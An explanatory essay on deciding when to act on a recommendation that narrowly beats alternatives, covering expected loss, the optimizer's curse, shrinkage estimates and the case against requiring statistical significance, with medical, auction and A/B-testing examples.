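# When to act on a recommendation that barely beats the alternatives

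## What a small margin does and does not tell you

Many decisions start from a ranked list. A funding panel orders grant applications by score, and an AI system may list possible diagnoses with their probabilities. The option at the top is the *recommendation*. It usually leads by enough to make the choice easy. When the lead is slight, say 52 points to 50, the person choosing has to decide how much weight to give it. Most of the tools for this come from statistics and from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

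An option's *estimated value* is a best guess at how good it will turn out to be, measured in whatever matters to the chooser, such as money, years of life or patients cured. Its *true value* is what the estimate would be with unlimited evidence. The *margin* is the top-ranked option's estimated value minus the runner-up's, and *estimation error* is the difference between an estimate and the true value. Nobody can know the error in a single case, but the accuracy of past estimates or the amount of data behind an estimate often shows how large errors tend to be. Statisticians express that typical size as a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two in three are smaller than one standard deviation and about 19 in 20 are smaller than two.

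Suppose option A has an estimated value of 52 and option B has 50, both already corrected for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate in a set to be too high. If the typical error in the 2-point margin is 1 point, A is almost certainly better, by a couple of points. If the typical error is 10 points, A could easily be better by 12, or B by 8.

### Two kinds of close call

A narrow margin can arise in two ways, and the ranked list doesn't show which one applies. The options may be almost equal, in which case picking the wrong one makes very little difference. Or the estimates may be too rough to separate options that are actually far apart, in which case the wrong pick can be much worse than the best option.

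In medicine, the harmless case is called a toss-up. The physicians Jerome Kassirer and Stephen Pauker published an article titled *The toss-up* in 1981. Richardson and Detsky, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, a 1995 guide for doctors, use the term for a decision analysis in which two treatments come out equally good or equally bad, or nearly so. (Such an analysis multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the products for each treatment.) They count an average gain of a few days of life expectancy as a toss-up, and a gain of two months or more as important. A few days is still a real difference that a big enough study could measure, but it counts as a toss-up because the average patient on the worse treatment loses so little.

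The main example is a man with a weakened, enlarged heart who might take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. An earlier analysis estimated that warfarin gives 55-year-olds an average gain of 115 days of quality-adjusted life, which is too large to call a toss-up. But that analysis assumed that taking the drug does not reduce quality of life. If a patient rates a year on warfarin at 0.92 of a normal year, the two options are exactly equal, and if he rates it lower, going without the drug is better. A doctor who doesn't know how the patient feels about the drug might therefore see a tie where the patient has a clear best option, and could find that option by asking.

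Richardson and Detsky recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means varying each uncertain input across its plausible range and seeing how the result changes. If the two treatments stay level throughout, the doctor can be confident that they are equivalent. If one does much better under some plausible inputs and the other under different ones, the treatments are not equivalent, and the analyst doesn't know which is better.

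The same ambiguity arises when people use AI predictions. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of clinicians making critical-care decisions with AI, describes a participant who compared a patient's predicted risk with and without diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. The participant went with the better prediction, assuming it was based on data from about 100 patients. If each prediction were based on 100 similar patients, of whom about 20 died, chance alone would give each death rate a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the difference between the two rates one of nearly 6. A two-point advantage for diuretics would then be weak evidence. In other cases, predictions that barely differed between treatments led some clinicians to acknowledge equipoise, meaning they saw no reason to prefer either. That conclusion is sound when the predictions are precise, but when they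 are rough, similar numbers show only that the tool isn't precise enough to distinguish the treatments.

### The expected loss of taking the first option

One number separates the two kinds of close call. Write m for the margin and s for the standard deviation of the error in it, and suppose that the true difference between A and B, given everything the chooser knows, follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. The *expected loss* of taking A now is the average regret:

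expected loss = s × [φ(m/s) − (m/s) × (1 − Φ(m/s))]

Here m/s is the margin in standard deviations. The small phi, φ(m/s), is the height of the standard bell curve at that distance from its centre. It is 0.399 at the centre and falls towards zero on either side. The capital phi, Φ(m/s), is the share of the area under the curve to the left of the same point, so 1 − Φ(m/s) is the chance that B is truly better.

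The formula averages the loss from choosing A over all the possible truths. The loss is B's lead when B is better and zero otherwise. Estimation error creates those leads and contributes s × φ(m/s) to the average. But A's expected advantage of m reduces B's lead in every case where B is better, so the formula subtracts m times the probability that B is better. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) gives a general expression for the average of a normal quantity that counts as zero whenever it is negative. B's lead over A is such a quantity, with mean −m, and applying the expression to it gives the formula above.

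Suppose A scores 52 and B scores 50, so the margin m is 2 points, and the error in that margin is normally distributed with standard deviation s. If s is 1 point, the chance that B is better is 2.3% and the expected loss from choosing A is 0.0085 points. If s is 10 points, the chance is 42% and the expected loss is 3.07 points, about 360 times as much.

The expected loss from taking A also limits how much further information can be worth. Suppose the chooser could learn both true values before choosing. If A is truly better, the chooser still takes A and gains nothing from knowing. If B is better, the chooser switches and gains exactly what taking A would have lost. The average gain from knowing the true values therefore equals the average loss from choosing without them. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out this identity and names the quantity the expected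 value of perfect information. In the noisy version of the example, a chooser with perfect information would get 55.07 on average, while one who takes A gets 52. Real information is imperfect, so the difference of 3.07 is a ceiling on the *value of information* from any test, study or adviser, before subtracting what it costs.

The table extends the example to other margins and errors.

| Margin | Standard deviation of its error | Chance that B is better | Average lead of B when B is better | Expected loss of taking A |
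|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.37 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 5 | 34% | 3.3 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 42% | 7.3 | 3.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 16% | 5.3 | 0.83 |

In the fourth row, two precise estimates are exactly tied, so the chance of choosing wrongly is 50%, but the expected loss is only 0.40. With a ten-point lead between rough estimates, the choice is right 84% of the time, but the expected loss is twice as large. Anyone who looks only at the chance of a mistake will worry about the tie and accept the ten-point lead without concern.

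How the expected loss compares with the margin depends only on the ratio of error to margin. In *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) considered a treatment with an expected advantage of 1 over the standard one, at increasing levels of uncertainty. The expected loss reached half the advantage at a standard deviation of 2.3 and equalled it at 3.6. For a margin of 2, the expected loss equals the margin at a standard deviation of about 7.2. For decision-makers who want to penalise uncertainty, they propose subtracting the expected loss from the expected value. Someone who cares only about the average result still chooses A, however large s is, because the expected loss from choosing B is always greater by m (5.07 against 3.07 in the noisy example).

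Even a large error in the estimates does no harm if the margin is larger. Ades and colleagues reanalysed several cases, including a British guideline that compared 13 classes of treatment for giving up smoking with a placebo. The size of the effects was quite uncertain, but allowing for expected loss hardly changed the comparison with placebo, because most of the treatments were so far ahead of it.

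These conclusions depend on s, which is easy to get wrong. It measures the error in the difference between the options, which can be much smaller than the error in either estimate. If A and B each have a standard deviation of about 7 and their errors are unrelated, s is 10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, perhaps because the same optimistic assumption inflates both, s is 1. The same error bars for A and B are therefore compatible with either version of the example. The spread of results from one patient or case to the next is a separate quantity. Richardson and Detsky point out that some patients gain far more than the average and others far less, and this would be true even if researchers knew the average exactly.

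The more dangerous mistake is to leave out sources of uncertainty. Ades and colleagues note that formal calculations often omit doubts about biased studies, the structure of a model or the choice of data. Setting s to 1 when it is really 5 understates the expected loss by a factor of about 135.

Lee and colleagues compared three inhaler therapies using trial data on 449 patients with chronic lung disease. They valued a year in full health at 50,000 Canadian dollars and subtracted the cost of care. Single-inhaler therapy came first, $2,668 per patient ahead of triple-inhaler therapy, but the standard deviation of that difference was $4,645. For those two therapies alone, the formula gives a 28% chance that the triple inhaler is better and an expected loss of roughly $820 per patient. With the double inhaler included, Lee and colleagues calculated an expected loss of $1,019. Resampling the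 trial data, which doesn't assume a normal curve, gave $976, and the gap between the two estimates is within the resampling's own sampling error. They warn that the formula can mislead when the data don't fit a normal curve. Averages over many patients usually come close to one, but a model's output needs to be checked before the formula is used.

### Points, probabilities and value

The calculation works only if 2 points have a definite value, and for many scores they don't. If you square the scores in the example, A leads by 2,704 to 2,500. The order is the same, but the margin is now 204 instead of 2. If a score only ranks options, its margin has no meaning until someone connects the points to results people care about.

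Probabilities have a fixed scale, but you still need to know what is at stake to judge how much a difference between them matters. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and colleagues (2023) imagine a traveller who would catch a train 70% of the time by one bus and 67% of the time by another. If missing the train means a ten-minute wait, those three percentage points are worth 18 seconds on average. If it means buying a new $200 ticket, they are worth $6. Raiffa and Schlaifer do a similar conversion for a clinic director comparing an old drug with a new one. The director takes the difference in cure rates, subtracts the improvement needed to make up for the new drug's side effects, and multiplies the result by the number of patients affected. With 1,000 patients, a two-point advantage is worth 20 extra cures, or nothing if it takes two points to make up for the side effects.

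A system's *confidence* is its estimated probability that its recommendation is correct, which in the example would be 97.7% with s = 1 and 58% with s = 10. It is easily confused with the chance that an option will succeed, and it leaves out how bad a mistake would be. Ades and colleagues describe three imaginary treatments with expected benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The first is almost certain to help, and the other two each have a 97.7% chance of helping. Ranking by that chance puts the weakest treatment first, while ranking by expected benefit puts it last. Allowing for expected loss changes almost nothing, because the rare failures of the better treatments are small compared with their usual gains.

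Utilities, the numbers decision theorists use for how much a person values an outcome, are the right inputs for the formula, but their scale is a choice. A margin of 0.005 is worth less than two days in full health if 1 stands for a year in full health, but it could be worth dozens of lives if 1 stands for saving a whole town. m and s must be in the same units, and the expected loss is then in those units too.

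### The available responses

Someone given a recommendation that barely beats the alternatives can act on it, learn more first, or defer to another decider, such as a specialist or a stronger model. If the options really are equally good, the person can also break the tie by another rule, such as taking the cheaper option or drawing lots.

With s = 1, acting is the obvious choice, because even perfect information would add less than a hundredth of a point. With s = 10, a test or second opinion could add up to about 3 points, and whether to seek one depends on its cost and how much of the uncertainty it would remove. Drawing lots would be a poor response when s = 10, because it would lower the average result from 52 to 51 without giving the chooser any new information.

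## Correcting the margin for noise and selection

The scores of 52 and 50 in the running example were already free of the optimizer's curse. Most ranked lists show raw estimates, and the top one is likely to be too high even if the people who made them favored no option. Correcting for this usually narrows the margin and sometimes puts the second option first. From here on, 52 and 50 are raw estimates.

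### Why the highest estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, start with three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so each estimate is unbiased. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the luckiest error. That estimate averages 0.85 while the option is worth zero, so the *expected disappointment*, the average shortfall from estimate to true value, is 0.85.

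The same thing happens when the options differ in value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. Take the chosen option's estimate and subtract its true value. The result is at least as large as the same estimate minus the true value of the best option, because no option is worth more than the best one.
2. That second figure is at least as large as the best option's own estimate minus its own true value, because the chosen option has the highest estimate.
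3. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so the last figure averages zero. The first must therefore average zero or more.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. In units of the error's standard deviation, it is 0.56 for two equally good options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Noise also creates a margin between equally good options. Two of them finish 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, but the top two of ten are only 0.54 apart. Noise alone therefore tends to produce a close finish at the top of a long list, with both leaders' scores inflated. If A and B in the running example were equally good and the error in their difference had a standard deviation of 10, one of them would still lead by 2 points or more 84% of the time.

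Economists know the auction version as the *winner's curse*. When several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and overpay. According to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The review also covers classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the average winning bid was $10.01. The jar is the better evidence because its value was known, whereas the Alaskan figures show only how far the winners were above the next bidder. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the predicted profit.

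The disappointment shrinks slowly as the real differences between the options grow. Smith and Winkler's paper also covers three options with evenly spaced true values. Its original figures for that case were wrong, so the table uses the corrected ones from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Both the spacing and the disappointment are in standard deviations of the error.

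| True gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1.0, less than half the correct figure, and Ben-Haim reprints the old numbers. In the second row, the chooser picks the wrong option more than half the time but loses at most 0.4 by doing so, the difference between the best and worst options. The forecast is off by about twice that on average.

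### Shrinking the estimates

A bidder can guard against the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimate. Someone choosing from a ranked list can make a similar correction using *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards an average and moves noisier estimates further.

This takes two numbers that the list doesn't show: the average true value of options of this kind, and how widely their true values vary. Together they make up a *prior*, a description of what to expect of an option before seeing its estimate. Write p for the prior mean, t for the standard deviation of true values around it, and e for the standard deviation of an option's estimation error. Estimates vary more than true values do, because they contain both the real differences and the errors. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the estimates (the square of their standard deviation) is t² + e², and only t² of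 it comes from real differences. So when an estimate is some distance above p, the share of that distance which is real, on average, is

w = t² / (t² + e²)

and the corrected estimate is

p + w × (estimate − p)

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, this is exactly the average true value of all options that would get that estimate.

Suppose the prior mean is 40 and the prior standard deviation is 10. A's estimate of 52 has an error of 10, so w is 100/200, or 0.5, and halving its 12-point lead over the prior mean shrinks the estimate to 46. B's estimate of 50 has an error of 5, so w is 100/125, or 0.8, and the estimate shrinks only to 48. The correction turns A's 2-point lead into a 2-point lead for B. The probability that B is truly better is only 59%, but choosing A still means giving up 2 points on average.

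The order reverses because the errors are unequal. If both estimates had an error of 10, A would shrink to 46 and B to 45. With a common prior and equal errors, w is the same for every option, so shrinkage multiplies the margin by w and doesn't change the order. When the errors differ, a narrow margin is easy to overturn. With B as above, A loses its two-point lead once its error exceeds about 7. If A had started at 60, it would keep its lead until its error exceeded 12.

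Shrinkage can also favour the noisier option. If the prior mean were 60, both estimates would be below it and the noisier one would rise further. A would go up to 56 and B to 52, doubling the margin.

A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives an example with more options in which the option with the highest estimate is not the best. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first is labeled 50, which is essentially exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. Someone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

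*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that, if the prior is right, ranking options by their corrected estimates removes the disappointment and gives the best choices on average. An option's corrected estimate is its average true value given the data. The chosen option's true value therefore matches its corrected estimate on average, and no other rule using the same data can do better on average than choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate.

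### Errors that the options share

So far we have treated the errors as independent, but often they aren't. Smith and Winkler give the example of alternative plans for developing an oil field, where every plan's value may depend on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, all the plans look better than they are.

If A's estimate is its true value plus a shared error c and its own error a, and B's is its true value plus c and its own error b, then the difference between the estimates is the true difference plus a − b. The shared error cancels, so it doesn't affect which option looks best and adds nothing to the optimizer's curse. Both plans can still fall far short of their forecasts, because each forecast still contains c.

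Shrinking A and B separately ignores the correlation between their errors. In the version of the running example where errors of about 7 have a correlation of 0.99, the error in the difference is only 1. With a prior standard deviation of 10, separate shrinkage would cut the two-point margin to 1.33. The right correction is to shrink the difference itself, using its error and the spread of true differences, which is about 14. This leaves the margin at 1.99.

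An error shared by two estimates cancels completely only if it affects both equally. Suppose plan A would recover 40% of the oil in a field and plan B 38%, and the estimate of the oil in place is 10 million barrels too high. The error inflates A's estimated recovery by 4 million barrels and B's by 3.8 million, so it inflates the margin between them by only 0.2 million. If the alternative to A is leaving the field alone, the error inflates the margin by the full 4 million.

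### A good choice with a bad forecast

The optimizer's curse is mainly a problem of forecasting. Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will yield is too optimistic, though the decisions themselves aren't necessarily bad.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, work out how the two problems are related. They study experiments in which a firm tries several versions of something and adopts the one with the best result, and they separate two errors that both go by the name of winner's curse. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the winner's estimate and leaves the regret:

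selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

Suppose A wins with an estimate of 52, its true value is 47, and B's true value is 49. The selective curse is 5, the global curse is 3, and the regret is 2. Revising A's estimate from 52 to 47 after the choice would make the forecast exactly right but leave the regret at 2, because regret depends only on which option the firm picked.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments on 20 to 100 people split evenly between two treatments, repeating each setting 20,000 times. They compared the uncorrected estimate with corrections that included shrinkage, resampling and cross-fitting. Cross-fitting picks a winner on one half of the data, measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the treatments were equal or moderately different, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecast of the winner's value.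 When the true gap was large, at 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was an adequate forecast. The uncorrected estimate was also the best choice for regret whenever the treatments differed.

The reason is sample size. Average regret is the true gap multiplied by the chance that noise makes the worse treatment look better, and that chance is lowest when the comparison uses all the data. With a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations and 50 people per treatment, Berman and colleagues' formula gives a 16% chance of picking the worse treatment when all the data are used. Holding back half the data to measure the winner raises that chance to 24%, which increases average regret by half. Anyone who needs both a choice and a forecast can choose using all the data and then correct the winner's estimate.

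This is consistent with the reversal from 52 and 50 to 46 and 48. The simulated treatments had groups of equal size and therefore nearly equal errors, so shrinkage towards a common average couldn't change their order. The same is true of a second set of simulations, which Berman and colleagues matched to data from Optimizely, a platform for testing versions of web pages. In those simulations, 82% of the versions had no effect, and the uncorrected estimate had the lowest regret for two to ten versions. These results support using raw estimates when every option has had the same scrutiny, but they don't apply to comparisons between a well-studied option and a speculative one.

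The forecast also affects the choice when acting on the recommendation has a cost. A firm testing a new version against its current one has to judge whether the gain will exceed the cost of switching, and an inflated estimate can make a losing switch look worthwhile. But corrections that remove bias usually add variance, so the corrected estimate may be too imprecise to show whether the new version is better at all.

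### When there is no obvious prior

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian correction requires probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get them. This is a serious difficulty, because a different prior can give a different winner. But as the prior gets wider, w approaches 1 and the corrected estimates approach the raw ones. Taking 52 and 50 at face value, without a prior, therefore amounts to assuming that true values could lie almost anywhere, which few people who have seen earlier options of the same kind believe.

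Those earlier options are the natural source of a prior. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) estimate the spread of true effects from past experiments at Meta and use it to shrink new results. They shrink extreme results less, so a real breakthrough keeps nearly all of its estimated effect. *SAGE* (2026) applies ordinary shrinkage to a system that tests variants of a language model's instructions and promotes the one with the largest gain. The noise there was greater than the spread of true effects, so the correction moves a typical winner more than halfway back to the average.

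Without past cases, the spread of true values has to be estimated from the options themselves, and two close options aren't enough to do that. In their two-treatment simulations, Berman and colleagues estimate the variance of true values by squaring the margin, subtracting the two error variances, halving the result, and setting any negative result to zero. For estimates of 52 and 50 with errors of 10 and 5, (4 − 125)/2 is negative, so the variance is set to zero and both estimates shrink to 51. The method produces a tie whenever the margin is smaller than its own error, even if the true values are far apart.

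A wrong prior can also make the choice worse. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied estimates of how often children from poor families in each US neighbourhood grow up to have high incomes. Neighbourhoods with few poor families have noisier estimates, but they also tend to be richer places where poor children do better. Shrinking every estimate towards one national average therefore pulls the estimates for those places down too far. On a few of the 15 measures, picking neighbourhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than picking by the raw ones. Chen instead shrinks each estimate towards the average for places with similarly noisy estimates. In the running example, if options as noisy as A averaged 46 and options as precise as B averaged 40, A would shrink to 49 and stay ahead of B's 48.

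Some corrections need no prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) estimates the winner's true value, taking into account that it won. This helps with the forecast, but Berman and colleagues point out that the resulting range of plausible values can become infinitely wide when the top options are nearly tied. A hybrid version limits the width, but it was too cautious in their simulations.

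Even a good prior doesn't correct for every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues distinguish choosing among different product changes, where shrinkage is enough, from testing a single change several times and keeping only the tests it passed. If A's 52 is the best of five attempts to score A, shrinking it as if it were the only attempt still leaves it too high.

A chooser who can't settle on a prior can still work out which priors would change the decision. With an error of 10 for A, an error of 5 for B and a prior standard deviation of 10, B comes out ahead only if the prior mean is below 46.7. Someone who is confident that options of this kind average between 35 and 45 can therefore take B without knowing the exact figure. But if the prior standard deviation were 20, the cutoff would fall to 38.7, and with a prior mean of 40 A would keep its lead, by 0.2 points.

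## Choosing when the decision cannot wait

When someone has to choose now, the standard advice in decision theory is to take the option with the highest expected value, however small its lead. Expected value here means the estimate after correcting for noise and selection. Suppose A is 2 points ahead of B after correction, and the standard deviation of the error in that margin is 10. Choosing B would give up 2 points on average without removing the uncertainty.

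A's lead isn't *statistically significant*, so many people would hesitate to choose it. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the options were truly equal. With normal errors, that takes a lead of about 1.96 standard deviations, or 19.6 points in this example. If the estimates needed no shrinkage, someone who kept B until A passed this test could be turning down an expected gain of 19 points.

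### The case against requiring significance

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, made this argument about health care, where funders often have to choose between treatments using imprecise trials. Choosing which treatment to use now is separate from deciding whether to pay for more research. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied this distinction to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks, and experts' guesses at how long the drug would keep working averaged 78 weeks, with a standard deviation of 47. That uncertainty affects the case for more research, but patients need treatment in the meantime, and withholding the drug is also a treatment decision.

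The traveller in the bus example of Vickers and colleagues is in the same position. The downtown bus's lead of 70% to 67% rests on sparse data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points in favour of the downtown bus to 7 points against it. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the buses were equally reliable, is 0.6. The difference is far from significant, but the traveller still has to board one of the buses. If the errors are normal and there is no other information, the downtown bus has about a 72% chance of being the better one. A traveller who chose by tossing a coin would catch the train 68.5% of the time on average, instead of 70%. Vickers and colleagues would take the downtown bus even if its lead were half a point.

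Their medical example concerns men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Doctors can biopsy all of them, or use a prediction model and biopsy only those with at least a 10% risk of high-grade cancer. A doctor who sets the threshold at 10% is willing to do nine unnecessary biopsies to find one such cancer. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, using the model is as good as avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. The p-value is 0.058, just short of significance. Based on the same figures, the model has roughly a 97% chance of being better than biopsying everyone, but doctors who required significance would still biopsy all the men.

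Vickers and colleagues also estimated how many men a study would need for a reasonable chance of a significant result. The last column is for comparing two models when the difference between them is half as large.

| Risk threshold for a biopsy | Model against biopsying everyone | Model against another model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,400 to 3,000 | 10,000 to 12,000 |
| 7.5% | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| 5% | more than 250,000 | many millions |

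Halving a margin quadruples the sample needed to detect it. The closest comparisons therefore need the largest studies, even though a wrong choice between close options usually does little harm. Vickers and colleagues still see a use for significance tests at an earlier stage, because they would want trials to show that a drug works before anyone considers it an option.

In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, Manski and Tetenov (2020) calculated how much a significance requirement can harm patients, using the design of an early trial in China of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers who ran the trial reported no benefit.

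Suppose the drugs truly cut the death rate from 25% to 20%. In trials of this size, doctors who required significance would reject the drugs 87% of the time, causing an average of 4.3 extra deaths per 100 patients. Doctors who picked the treatment with the better result would reject them 21% of the time, causing an average of 1.1 extra deaths per 100. Manski and Tetenov then searched all possible pairs of death rates for each rule's worst case. The highest expected loss was 7.1 deaths per 100 patients with the significance test and 1.2 with picking the better result. Doctors using the test would need about 4,000 patients in each group to match the worst case that picking the better result achieves with 100.

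Those are worst cases, and the test is much safer when a new drug is harmful. If the drugs raised the death rate to 30%, doctors using the test would adopt them 0.3% of the time, compared with roughly 21% for doctors who picked the better result. If every candidate drug either lowered or raised the death rate by five points, the test would save more lives than picking the better result only when fewer than about a quarter of the candidates were helpful. Even then, a doctor who knew how rare helpful drugs were could do better by including that knowledge in the prior. The much larger Recovery trial later found that lopinavir–ritonavir didn't reduce deaths, so the lead in the first trial was probably noise, and patients given the drugs because of it would have had the side effects without the benefit.

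### Counting every cost

Choosing the option with the highest expected value is good advice only if the values include everything that matters. The bus example assumes that the routes are otherwise much alike, and the biopsy calculation leaves out the burden of using the model. Avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men saves 0.09 biopsies per man. If the model required each man to have an extra scan that was a tenth as bad as a biopsy, biopsying everyone would be better.

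The loss from switching is easy to forget. If B is already in place and moving to A would lose 3 points to retraining and disruption, A's 2-point lead becomes a 1-point deficit, and keeping B is the right choice. The lead and the loss have to be measured over the same period. If A is better by 2 points a year and switching loses 3 points once, A makes up for the loss after 18 months.

Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, works through the case of a company considering an innovation that costs $10,000. Before any testing, the company's prior for the benefit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. An experiment then gives an unbiased estimate of the benefit. The company should shrink the estimate towards zero and adopt the innovation if the result is more than the cost. With C for the cost, t for the prior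 standard deviation and e for the standard deviation of the experiment's error, it should adopt if

estimate > C × (1 + e²/t²)

The table compares this with a common significance test, adopting whenever the estimate is at least two standard errors above zero. Gelman gives the expected-value thresholds for the two larger standard errors, and the first row applies the same formula to a more precise experiment.

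| Error in the estimate | Adopt on expected value above | Adopt on significance above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,001 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,100 | $20,000 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

With the precise experiment, an estimated benefit of $3,000 is significant, but adopting the innovation would lose about $7,000. With the roughest experiment, an estimate of $50,000 is only half a standard deviation from zero. It shrinks to $25,000, which still leaves an expected profit of $15,000. Testing whether the benefit exceeds $10,000, instead of zero, would prevent the mistake with the precise experiment but raise the threshold with the roughest one to $210,000.

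Gelman shows that a fixed significance threshold suits one kind of chooser, who cares only about whether the choice is right, not about how much is at stake. For a chooser with no prior information, requiring a 97.5% probability of a benefit means treating a wrong adoption as 39 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That ratio stays the same whether the missed gain is 50 cents or a billion dollars. *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2018) raises the same objection to the use of hypothesis tests in medicine. Trial designers conventionally allow a 5% chance of approving a treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20% chance of missing one that is better. Manski points out that nothing in the theory of testing justifies those figures for a doctor concerned with patients' welfare.

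### Favouring the option already in place

A switching cost is a good reason to keep B, but familiarity alone isn't. One way to tell them apart is to imagine setting up either option from scratch. Both would then require retraining, so A should win by its 2 points. Someone who would still pick B may know of an advantage that the estimates leave out, and if so, they should be able to name it and give it a value. If they can't, they are probably just used to B.

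A long track record isn't a switching cost either. It makes B's estimate more precise, and shrinkage already accounts for that, which is how B overtook A in the earlier example. Requiring a larger lead from A because it is less well tested would count the same evidence twice.

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post about Claxton's argument, describes the losses from a wrong choice as symmetrical. If one treatment would give a patient an extra month of life, a patient who gets the other loses that month, whichever treatment is current practice.

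Manski and Tetenov accept that deferring to standard care can be reasonable where it is known to work well. In early 2020, however, doctors had developed the standard care for COVID-19 quickly in an emergency, and nobody had shown that it worked well. Manski and Tetenov also argue that a trial would be unethical if researchers expected the new treatment to be worse, so neither treatment should be favored at the start.

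Their argument covers trials of carefully chosen treatments, without financial conflicts of interest, that report every outcome relevant to patients. When a company submits evidence for its own product, the estimate may be inflated in ways its stated error doesn't reflect, which gives a regulator some reason to set a hurdle in advance. Gelman opposes significance thresholds but concedes that a Bayesian decision analysis gives researchers many ways to make mistakes or cheat. But one hurdle won't suit every case. Claxton and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on how many patients stand to benefit, what is already known and what further research would cost.

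### Choosers who dislike risk

Choosing by expected value alone also assumes that the chooser is *risk-neutral*, meaning that only the average result matters. This is reasonable for an organisation that makes many similar decisions. With a margin of 2 and an error of 10, A has a 58% chance of being better than B in a single decision. Over 100 such decisions with unrelated errors, the expected gain is 200 points with a standard deviation of 100, so the chance of a net gain is nearly 98%. If all the estimates share the same flaw, though, the errors won't cancel.

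A patient may face the choice only once, which can be a reason to penalise uncertainty. Ades and colleagues do this by subtracting expected loss from expected value, and they call the result *loss-adjusted expected value*. They compare each new treatment with a reference treatment, usually the standard one, and keep the reference if the new treatment's adjusted advantage is negative. In the running example with B as the reference, A's adjusted advantage is 2 − 3.07, or −1.07, so a committee using this rule would keep B.

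With normally distributed errors, the adjusted value is positive when the margin is more than about 0.28 standard deviations of its error, which corresponds to more than a 61% chance that the new treatment is better. This step therefore works like a significance test with a threshold of 0.28 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

A risk-neutral person can reply that the adjustment includes the expected loss from switching to A but not the larger expected loss from keeping B. If A were the reference, B's adjusted value would be −2 − 5.07 = −7.07, and the committee would keep A. When the comparison is this close, a committee that follows the rule keeps whichever treatment is already in use.

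The adjustment also doesn't account for which treatment is uncertain. If doctors knew A's effect almost exactly and all the uncertainty were about B, a patient who disliked risk would have an extra reason to choose A. But A's adjusted value would still be −1.07, because the calculation uses only the error in the difference.

Decision theory usually accounts for risk aversion by including it in the values given to outcomes. A patient who would suffer more from losing 10 points than they would benefit from gaining 10 can give bad outcomes extra weight, then choose the treatment with the highest expected value on the new scale. Gelman's company doesn't need to do this, because the sums are small for a company of its size. The difficulty is deciding how much extra weight to give. Ades and colleagues consider such numbers somewhat arbitrary, and their own method doesn't need one. They acknowledge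 that their method may not suit life-threatening conditions, because people in poor health are sometimes willing to take more risk.

### Recommending several close options

A committee that writes guidelines doesn't have to recommend a single treatment, because doctors and patients make the final choice. Ades and colleagues propose recommending every treatment that is at least as good as the reference and within a *minimal important difference* (the smallest difference that clinicians consider worth acting on) of the best one. Doctors can then allow for differences between patients in side effects or response, which formal models seldom include. The risk-averse version of this rule also penalises uncertainty about how far each treatment falls short of the best.

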